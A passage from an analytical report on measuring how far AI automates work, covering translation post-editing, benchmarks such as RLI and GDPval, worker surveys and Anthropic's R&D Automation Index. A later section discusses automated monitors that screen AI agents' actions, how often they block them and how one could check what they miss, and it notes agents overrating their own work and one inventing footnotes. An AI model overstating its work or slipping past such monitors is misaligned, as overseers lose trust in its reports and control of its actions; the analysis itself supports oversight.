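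The sample covers over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, but it is not representative of all translation work. The company Translated included only six languages with plenty of training data: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It left out large customers, whose texts were much faster to edit because the machine had been customised for them. It also dropped every sentence that the translator had left unchanged, and sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, since those suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty.

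Dropping the unchanged sentences could hide a lot of progress. Suppose that 80 of 100 equally long sentences need editing, at 3 seconds per word, and the other 20 need only a check, at 1 second per word. If the machine improves so that only 40 need editing, still at 3 seconds per word, the average over all 100 sentences falls from 2.6 seconds to 1.8, but Time to Edit stays at 3. The filter also makes the comparison with human work odd. On one of the company's definitions, parity means matching the time needed to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes, so sentences that need editing would have to take no longer than sentences that don't.

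Other changes could have lowered the average editing time without any improvement in the machine. The company picks translators with a ranking system that considers more than 30 factors, including past performance and punctuality. The average would fall if the system got better at finding fast translators, or if the same translators became more practiced at post-editing. The mix of texts may also have changed.

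Payment per word is a further problem, because translators earn more per hour if they check less carefully, and falling rates give them a stronger reason to do so. In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, cited by Realtid, 46% of translators said that AI was pushing pay down. The company Translated says that its policy of also paying for machine-translated words has raised translators' pay by 25% on average. It also reports no significant change in the number of errors in finished work, which is the right test for rushing. But the company made this measurement itself, and reviewers can also miss errors that read fluently.

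Translated has an interest in the result because it sells both human and machine translation, but a fall of more than 40% over about eight years is probably too large for selection and haste to explain entirely. Translated's average of 2 seconds per word is less trustworthy than the trend. In Terribile's data from a few years earlier, the middle half of post-editing jobs took about 2.5 to 6.8 seconds per word, so even the fast end of that range was slower than Translated's average.

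It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track. If the trend had continued linearly, the average would have been about 1.4 seconds by March 2026. That month, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* put it at "closer to 2 seconds". If that was a new measurement, progress had nearly stopped, but the outlet more likely repeated the old figure. The linear trend was also not guaranteed to continue. Translated suspects that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that the trend looked steady only because computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency were all growing quickly.

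Newer claims of parity use different measures. In October 2026, TuttoTech's *Translated rilascia Lara 3, l’IA che batte ChatGPT e Claude* (2026) reported Translated's test of its latest model, Lara 3, on translations from English into 21 languages. Professional translators judged the texts without knowing which system had produced them. At least two out of three accepted Lara 3's translation without changes in 82% of cases, compared with 69% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for Google Translate. Again, the company was testing its own product. An agency that used Lara 3 would not know which 18% to correct, so a translator might still have to read everything.

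*Are you ready for the translation singularity*, a marketing article from a competitor, MachineTranslation.com, cites a 2025 evaluation of 46 systems by the firm Intento. For standard text, evaluators could not reliably tell the best systems' work from human translation. Results were more uneven for Ukrainian and Asian languages. These findings are evidence about quality but not about effort, because a draft as good as a colleague's can take just as long to check.

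Even if machine translation reached parity on schedule, translation would not be fully automated. At 1 second per word, checking a 1,000-word brochure takes about 17 minutes. Unaided translators in Terribile's data typically needed between 4.4 and 10.9 seconds per word, so the automation share would be between 77% and 91%. To get much closer to 100%, people would have to use some translations without checking them first. Zimmerman thinks this is already often the right choice for internal documents and product lists, but not for an encyclopedia.

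## Testing finished AI work against a quality threshold

How safe it is to skip the check depends on how often unedited output is good enough. Several research groups have measured this for many kinds of work besides translation. They give an AI system a complete job to do without human help and have the result judged against a standard for finished work. In February 2026, the highest pass rate was 4% on one test and 74% on another.

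### Would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. One freelancer had modelled a set of earbuds in 3D and animated five of their features, and another had arranged "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The test (RLI) has 240 projects and comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some much longer projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

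The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects in which a majority of evaluators pass the agent's work. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average. Scale AI valued them at $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so the rate weighted by pay was only 1.2%.

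Many failures were obvious. One client wanted a new picture of an existing ring with the diamond cut differently. The agent ignored the photograph and sent two pictures of new rings, which didn't match each other. Scale AI found that 46% of failed submissions were below professional quality, 36% were incomplete or malformed, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. (Some had several problems at once.)

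Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that different evaluators would pass the same projects. Nearly every project fails, so evaluators would usually agree by chance. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved it, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The set-up had also changed. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for 24 hours. The newer agents also had a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

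Better models probably account for much of the rise, though it is hard to say how much. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the earlier model Opus 4.5 passed only 4%, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. The critic may have contributed more than those changes. The Center for AI Safety found it especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

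The score also depends on the judge. The Center built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched theirs, at about 3%. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which were nearly three times and more than twice the human figures. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could be used to compare models. But a company that used it to approve deliverables would accept a lot of work that clients would reject.

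Such a judge can miss flaws like those in one of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs. The picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and current AI systems are poor at operating 3D software.

### As good as an expert, or merely usable

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* also compares AI output with a professional's, but its tasks are mostly research and writing. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience devised them for 44 occupations, and Brand and Burnham estimate that each task takes a person seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices. Expert judges compare the two pieces of work and choose the better one or call a tie.

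In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score on record, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%, for a total of 74%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%, for a total of 71%. The gap between the two is three points if ties count as passes and ten points if they don't.

OpenAI has since started using GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor in November. This gain doesn't show what proportion of the work would pass, and v2 scores are not comparable with the 74%.

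Beating an expert is also a different standard from being fit to use. A manager might be willing to send out a quote that is slightly worse than the expert's, and if both quotes contained a wrong price, the better one would still win the comparison. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the judges were encouraged to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial features.

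The *GDPval* paper considers how much time and money experts could save by overseeing a model. The break-even rule for trying the machine first gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose a seven-hour task takes one hour to review, and the expert catches every failure and redoes the 26% of tasks the model loses. She then spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, 60% less than if she did all the work herself. If the review takes three hours and the pass rate stays the same, she spends 4.8 hours and saves only 31%.

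*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, used an absolute standard instead of a comparison. It tested more than 40 language models on examples of text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer isn't useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. A 7 is minimally sufficient with no edits, an 8 is of average quality and a 9 is superior.

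The first version of the study, from March 2026, used more than 17,000 of these ratings and counted 7 or more as success. It estimated that the success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. In July, Mertens and colleagues published a revision with over 60,000 ratings. It estimates that the success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70% over the same period.

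Raising the quality threshold lowers these numbers a lot. The table uses the March version's curves, fitted to all its old and new models together, with task length in minutes (the unit consistent with the overall success rate of 60%).

| Time the task takes a person | Minimally sufficient or better | Average quality or better | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69% | 58% | 31% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
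| 8 hours | 56% | 45% | 24% |

At minimal quality, performance drops 13 points when task length rises from ten minutes to eight hours. On a one-hour task, it drops 35 points when the work must be superior rather than minimally sufficient. A company that wants to know how much of its work a model can do should therefore probably focus more on how good the work has to be than on how long it takes.

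A quality threshold is also harder to meet if the model must succeed repeatedly. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would correspond to a 91% success rate on a single attempt, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. Some questions are harder than others, so the single-attempt rate could be lower, but it can't be below 62.5%.

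### Task length and required success rate

The best-known measure that combines task length with success rate is METR's *time horizon*. METR, which also ran the programming trials described earlier, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

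Write $p$ for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $T$. The curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - b\log_{10} T$$

where $b$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on $b$:

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}} = 10^{\,\ln 4/b}$$

Suppose that $b = 2$ and that a model's 50% horizon is five hours. Its 80% horizon is then about one hour, its 90% horizon 24 minutes and its 99% horizon a minute and a half. An employer who can accept failure half the time, because failures are easy to spot, can give this model five-hour tasks, while one who needs it to be right 99% of the time can only give it tasks of a minute and a half or less.

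METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fit can move it a lot. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Becker said that measuring stronger models requires harder tasks. He added that an expert new to a task may take much longer than somebody who already knows the project, so a five-hour task in the test might take an employee less time.

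The horizon is a useful summary only if the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. In the March version of the MIT study, $b$ is only 0.31, which makes the 50% horizon about 30,000 times the 80% horizon. With a 50% horizon of five hours, the 80% horizon would be less than a second, which is too short to be a meaningful task length, so these models were not 80% reliable at any length. The study's own estimates show a smaller gap. In late 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take about a week, but 70% of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

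A flat curve also makes the same progress look fast or slow depending on which number people quote. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months, while the failure rate for tasks of a given length takes 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. Both can be true because doubling the length of a task lowers success by only about two percentage points. A gain of about two points, which users might not notice, is therefore enough to double the length of task a model can complete at the same success rate.

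The July revision projects that if the recent pace continues, models will reach 88% to 97% success at minimal quality on most text-based tasks by 2030. The researchers treat this as an upper bound and expect near-perfect success to take several years longer.

### Why the same models pass one test and fail another

Brand and Burnham, at the research organisation Epoch AI, compared RLI and GDPval with a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. The scores are the best achieved as of February 2026.

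| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly multimedia, such as 3D models and video | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations |
| Origin of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Invented by professionals and made harder for AI | Invented by professionals |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what the task needs |
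| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Judge | People | An AI with a marking scheme | People |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to the weakness of current models at anything other than text. Length looks like the weaker explanation. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its best score is less than half of GDPval's. And when the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they took the freelancers, success did not fall as the projects got longer. It therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for RLI. (With so few successes to analyse, a modest effect of length could still be hidden.)

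The kind of work seems to matter more. RLI requires agents to operate design software on a screen, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. A horizon 100 times shorter than five hours is three minutes. The tools also account for some of the difficulty. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops that RLI used, so agents had to use free substitutes.

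The MIT sample was easier for models in a different way, because the researchers kept only tasks where GPT-4 predicted that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Results also varied by field, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair jobs, such as writing up a fault. A different mix of occupations would have produced a different average, even with the same models and quality threshold.

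The models also received everything they needed. Murray points out in *How will AI automation hit* that the information needed at work may be incomplete, hard to bring together or subject to legal restrictions. Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not mean that "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today".

Tests on an organisation's own work avoid some of these problems, because the people who set the task already know what they would accept. In February 2026, an Epoch AI employee gave AI agents three pieces of his own work, and none of the results was good enough to use. One task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which is tedious but not difficult for a person. The best attempt copied the text but made up the footnotes. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a newer test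 of six models on real Epoch tasks. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One small research organisation is not a representative sample, but these results make it harder to read GDPval's 74% as the share of office work that models can already finish.

### What a pass rate leaves out

RLI's automation rate counts an empty file and a nearly finished video as the same failure. To detect smaller improvements, its evaluators also compare pairs of AI deliverables and convert the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Newer models were already scoring higher on that measure when hardly any of their work was acceptable.

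Partial credit can also be too generous, because a draft that looks 90% finished may be useless. In another task from the February test, the Epoch employee asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The final version was readable, but it had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, deals with this by giving zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A failed draft deserves credit if repairing it takes less time than starting again, but none of these scores measures that.

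They also leave out the time spent checking. A client who gives projects to Fable 5 doesn't know in advance which 15.8% will be acceptable. By the break-even rule, trying the model saves her time only if instructing and checking take less than 15.8% of the time the project takes by hand. For the median RLI project, that is about 1 hour 50 minutes. Checking would also be harder for her than for RLI's evaluators, who had a professional's finished version to compare with.

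RLI reports a figure for cost savings, but it counts the saving on a failed project as zero. The true saving is negative, because the client has paid for the attempt and spent time discovering that it failed.

The largest omission is work that people and machines do together. In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model gets one set of instructions, submits one result, and cannot ask questions or respond to comments. A designer might have Fable 5 build a rough 3D model, then fix the shape herself and finish in half her usual time. RLI would still record a failure if Fable 5 could not have finished the project alone.

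A passing result can also depend on human work that the test doesn't count. Each GDPval task had five contributors on average and went through several rounds of review, so the model received unusually complete instructions. An employee who wanted similar results on her own assignments would have to write equally complete instructions, and the time she spent on them would reduce the time the model saved.

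## Ratings of automation by workers, researchers and AI models

Benchmarks leave out the work that people and machines do together. An easy way to learn how they divide this work is to ask for ratings, which workers, AI researchers and AI models have all given. Their ratings cover far more tasks than anyone has timed, but it's often hard to tell what the raters meant.

### What workers want and what experts think possible

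Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own jobs. The study's new *Human Agency Scale* runs in the opposite direction to most automation scales, so a higher number means more human involvement. The last column applies the scale to one of the study's tasks, in which a credit analyst judges the risk of a loan. The details in that column are invented.

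| Level | Definition | The credit analyst's task |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the task alone | The agent reads the accounts and issues the risk rating |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best | The analyst explains one unusual item |
| H3 | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | The agent analyses the accounts, and the analyst assesses the managers |
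| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | The agent can't finish until the analyst settles several questions |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | The analyst directs every step |

Shao and colleagues recommend automation for tasks at H1 or H2, and *augmentation*, in which AI helps a person do the work, for tasks at H3 to H5. They don't regard a higher level as better.

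The study covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, drawn from 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, workers gave a short spoken interview about their jobs and then rated tasks they knew on scales from 1 to 5. They rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them completely, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. They also rated how much they and the AI would need to collaborate on it. Separately, 52 AI experts used the same scales to rate what existing systems could do.

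Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. The average was 4 or higher for only 7% of tasks and 2 or lower for only 6%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 45.2% of occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

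The wording of the second question makes that gap difficult to interpret. Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level workers want, but the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to hand over her expense reports, but doubts that AI could get them right, would truthfully answer 4 or 5. Some of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what AI can do, and workers might accept less involvement after seeing it succeed.

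The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.51 for the level of human involvement and 0.54 for capability. At least two experts rated each task, and further reviews kept the standard deviation of their ratings to 1 or less. An H2 from one expert and an H3 from another would meet that limit, although only the H2 is a recommendation to automate. The ratings are therefore better evidence about broad patterns than about any single task.

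Shao and colleagues also compared what workers want to automate with what AI can do. Tasks that workers want to hand over and AI can do are in a "green light" zone, while those that AI can do but workers want to keep are in a "red light" zone. Tasks that workers want to hand over but AI can't yet do are opportunities for research, and the rest have low priority. When the researchers matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to these tasks, 41% of the matches were in the red light or low priority zones. The capability ratings are from early 2025, so many of the research opportunities have probably moved into the green light zone since.

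### What workers say they already hand over

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers how workers use AI now, rather than how they would like to use it. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and keeping records. They recruited the panel by sampling home addresses at random, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers.

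One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, which 7.1% of respondents mentioned. A respondent counts the same whether AI replaced a yearly spreadsheet cleanup or a full-time assistant, so the 20% can't be converted into a share of work.

The person who delegates can also do more work than before. Suppose a manager used to spend 15 minutes briefing a contractor, who then worked for five hours. If she now spends 45 minutes instructing an AI system and checking its output, total human effort has fallen by 86%, but her own has tripled.

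Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work and on 53% of those in which it did most or all of the work. About one task in six took longer than before, regardless of how much the AI did. AI may have caused the saving, but people may also hand over more of a task when they are in a hurry or when AI is particularly good at it.

Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and extensively reworked or redid 5%. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. As in translation, a draft that needs no changes can still take a long time to check, and someone who uses a draft without reading it will also report no edits.

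### A rubric for AI research

A related approach is to have specialists rate every task in one kind of job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) applies it to AI research and development, because many forecasters expect AI progress to speed up greatly once AI can do this work. The closest occupation in the Labor Department's database has tasks so broad that one of them, solving problems that involve computer hardware and software, could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

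Epoch AI's researchers therefore compiled their own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running things, includes watching a training run, catching problems and getting the run back on course. They split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how much current AI automates each task.

| Rating | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
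|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the result |
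| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The researchers call these ratings "quite subjective" and invite others to improve on them. Rating is difficult partly because each step on the scale combines how much work the AI does with how closely a person directs it, and the two don't always match. If an engineer dictates every change but the AI types all the code, the rating would be a 4 based on the amount of work and a 3 based on the close direction. The role-based levels for AI agents, by contrast, describe the user's part but leave out how much work is left.

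The list of tasks may also go out of date. A human researcher writes memos to tell colleagues what she found, but AI systems might have other ways to share results. In that case, the task of writing memos would disappear without anyone having automated it.

### Anthropic's index

Three months later, Anthropic applied the same rubric to itself. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. It used its own models for the rating.

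In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, where "led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. To reach level 5, Claude would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. The share at level 4 was under 1% in February, although *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, dates the 1% to March.

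A percentage of "work" depends on how the rater weights each piece. Suppose Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person one hour, while each of the other 74 would take four. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Either weighting is acceptable, though weighting by hours comes closer to the automation share.

Using a model as the rater adds other problems. A model that reads work records will see the agent's long log but may miss the ten minutes in which a researcher realised that the experiment was pointless, because people don't write everything down. Models may also rate too generously. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the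 lack of a standard method. Outsiders could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing them. They should pay most attention to the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because the main result depends on it.

### How a small change can look large

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a much smaller change in Claude's part in the average task, because the share above a boundary can rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. Suppose that Claude's part in each task could be measured as a percentage, that level 4 starts at 70%, and that these percentages follow a bell curve. For the share at level 4 to go from 1% to 26%, the average would have to rise from 58% to 67% if the standard deviation is 5 points, but from 23% to 57% if it is 20 points.

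In August, 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and 26% was above level 3, so level 3 spans 1.92 standard deviations on a bell curve. For the share at level 4 to rise from 1% to 26%, the average must move by 1.68 standard deviations. On this model, the average piece of work rose by a little less than one level in six months. That is fast for a scale with six steps, but far less dramatic than the growth in the share at level 4, which was more than 26-fold. The calculation depends on the bell curve to set the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define, and real tasks may be distributed much less smoothly.

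Tasks can also move from level 3 to level 4 because people's habits change. Engineers might get used to an agent and stop directing it closely, for example, while the model's capabilities stay the same. The index would correctly record greater autonomy, but a forecaster could not infer from this that the model had become more capable.

Two organisations can disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold, even with good access. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

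### Do people know how much faster they are?

METR's 2025 trial is the best reason to doubt that workers can judge how much AI helps them better than a model can. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and gave nearly the same estimate after doing the work, but AI had slowed them down. The trial was too small, and its tools are too old, to show that people overestimate by the same amount now. It shows that experienced workers can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders them.

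In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about model use gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The numbers that staff report have grown enormously. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. (A 50% gain in productivity means a third less time for the same work, so using Claude in 60% of the work clearly didn't mean that Claude did 60% of it.) By October 2026, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

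That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's gain. METR's estimate was much lower. After eleven weeks of access to internal data, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

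Both numbers could be right. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work needed to produce a better model, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process then takes $0.5 + 0.5/12$, or 54%, of the original time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast.

People may also report how much faster they work when the researcher wants to know how much more value they produce. An analyst who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take could call herself 12 times as productive. If her team uses only two equally useful ones, she has doubled the value of her work. Some of the tasks that AI speeds up most may be ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

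METR's assessment is the closest thing so far to an outside check on Anthropic's index, but the index measures who does the work, while METR estimated how quickly the models improve. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff also told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. This fits the index's finding of no work at level 5, but neither the staff accounts nor METR's estimate can confirm the 26% figure.

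Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for a count of how researchers spend their time, which a competitor would find hard to use to build a better model.

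### Counting what people do

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose such counts, among other metrics, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They want companies to track how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it. No single metric is reliable, so they recommend using several together. The table lists some of these metrics and an obvious weakness of each.

| Metric | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
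|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still write code or mostly check it | People may stop checking because they are too busy |
| Trials that compare people and AI | How well each does the same work | Test tasks may be tidier than real ones |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | How much autonomy the company allows | Agents may rarely use a permission |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences the choices that matter most | A person may approve AI's advice without reading it |
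| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to computing | The share also rises if chips become more expensive |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors got past the checks | Nobody may ever find some of the errors |

The first row comes closest to measuring human effort and would help to interpret some of Anthropic's other figures. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour that an employee worked. An agent's hour may replace a day of human labour or none at all, so this ratio does not mean that machines did six-sevenths of the work. They also found that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor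 it instead.

Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*. Automation could narrow this gap by giving researchers more time to check work and by leaving detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer write code may lose the understanding they need to spot mistakes. It would be a bad sign if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviews found more defects in AI's work, though either change alone might be harmless.

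Anthropic's September post also gives figures on the oversight of its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system checks transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and that people see about 50 of these. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people read roughly one transcript per one to two million.

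Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. For AI-driven research alone, the share was 12%. Soni notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The figures also don't measure human effort well, because some safety research needs a lot of expert time and little computing.

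The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of the harmful actions they try. People could help to separate these explanations by reviewing a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through. To be 95% confident that harmful actions get through less than once in 47,000 actions, they would have to check about 141,000 and find none that were harmful.

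## Human involvement recorded in deployed systems

Robots, cars and AI agents in daily use leave records of when people step in and for how long. Unlike ratings, these records don't depend on what anybody remembers or believes. Robotics researchers developed the basic measures in the early 2000s to find out how many robots one person could run.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to be standing still. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long a person must then spend on it, which includes understanding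 the problem, deciding what to do and giving the instruction. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can run:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

With 20 minutes of neglect and 4 of interaction, fan-out is $(20+4)/4 = 6$. The operator spends 4 minutes on each of six robots in turn, and when she finishes with the sixth, the first needs her again. Each robot takes 4/24, or 17%, of her time. If a person would otherwise have to steer each robot continuously, the automation share is 83%.

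A long neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so the user can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for an hour, but if writing the instructions takes half an hour, one person can run only three such robots. Neglect time also depends on trust. If a nervous operator steps in after 10 minutes instead of 20, the same robot's fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

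Interaction time is harder to record because people spend most of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and how long robots stay active, then calculate interaction effort from those two figures.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that neither neglect time nor interaction time fully captures how well the robots work. Two robots might both take 20 minutes to fall below minimum acceptable performance, although one works perfectly until the last minute and the other gets steadily worse. A short interaction looks efficient even if a longer one would have given the robot a better plan.

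### When several machines need help at once

One person can run six robots only if no two need attention at the same time. In practice, these demands sometimes overlap, and one robot has to wait. The table comes from a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 20 and 4 minutes.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she attends to a robot (min) |
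|---|---|---|
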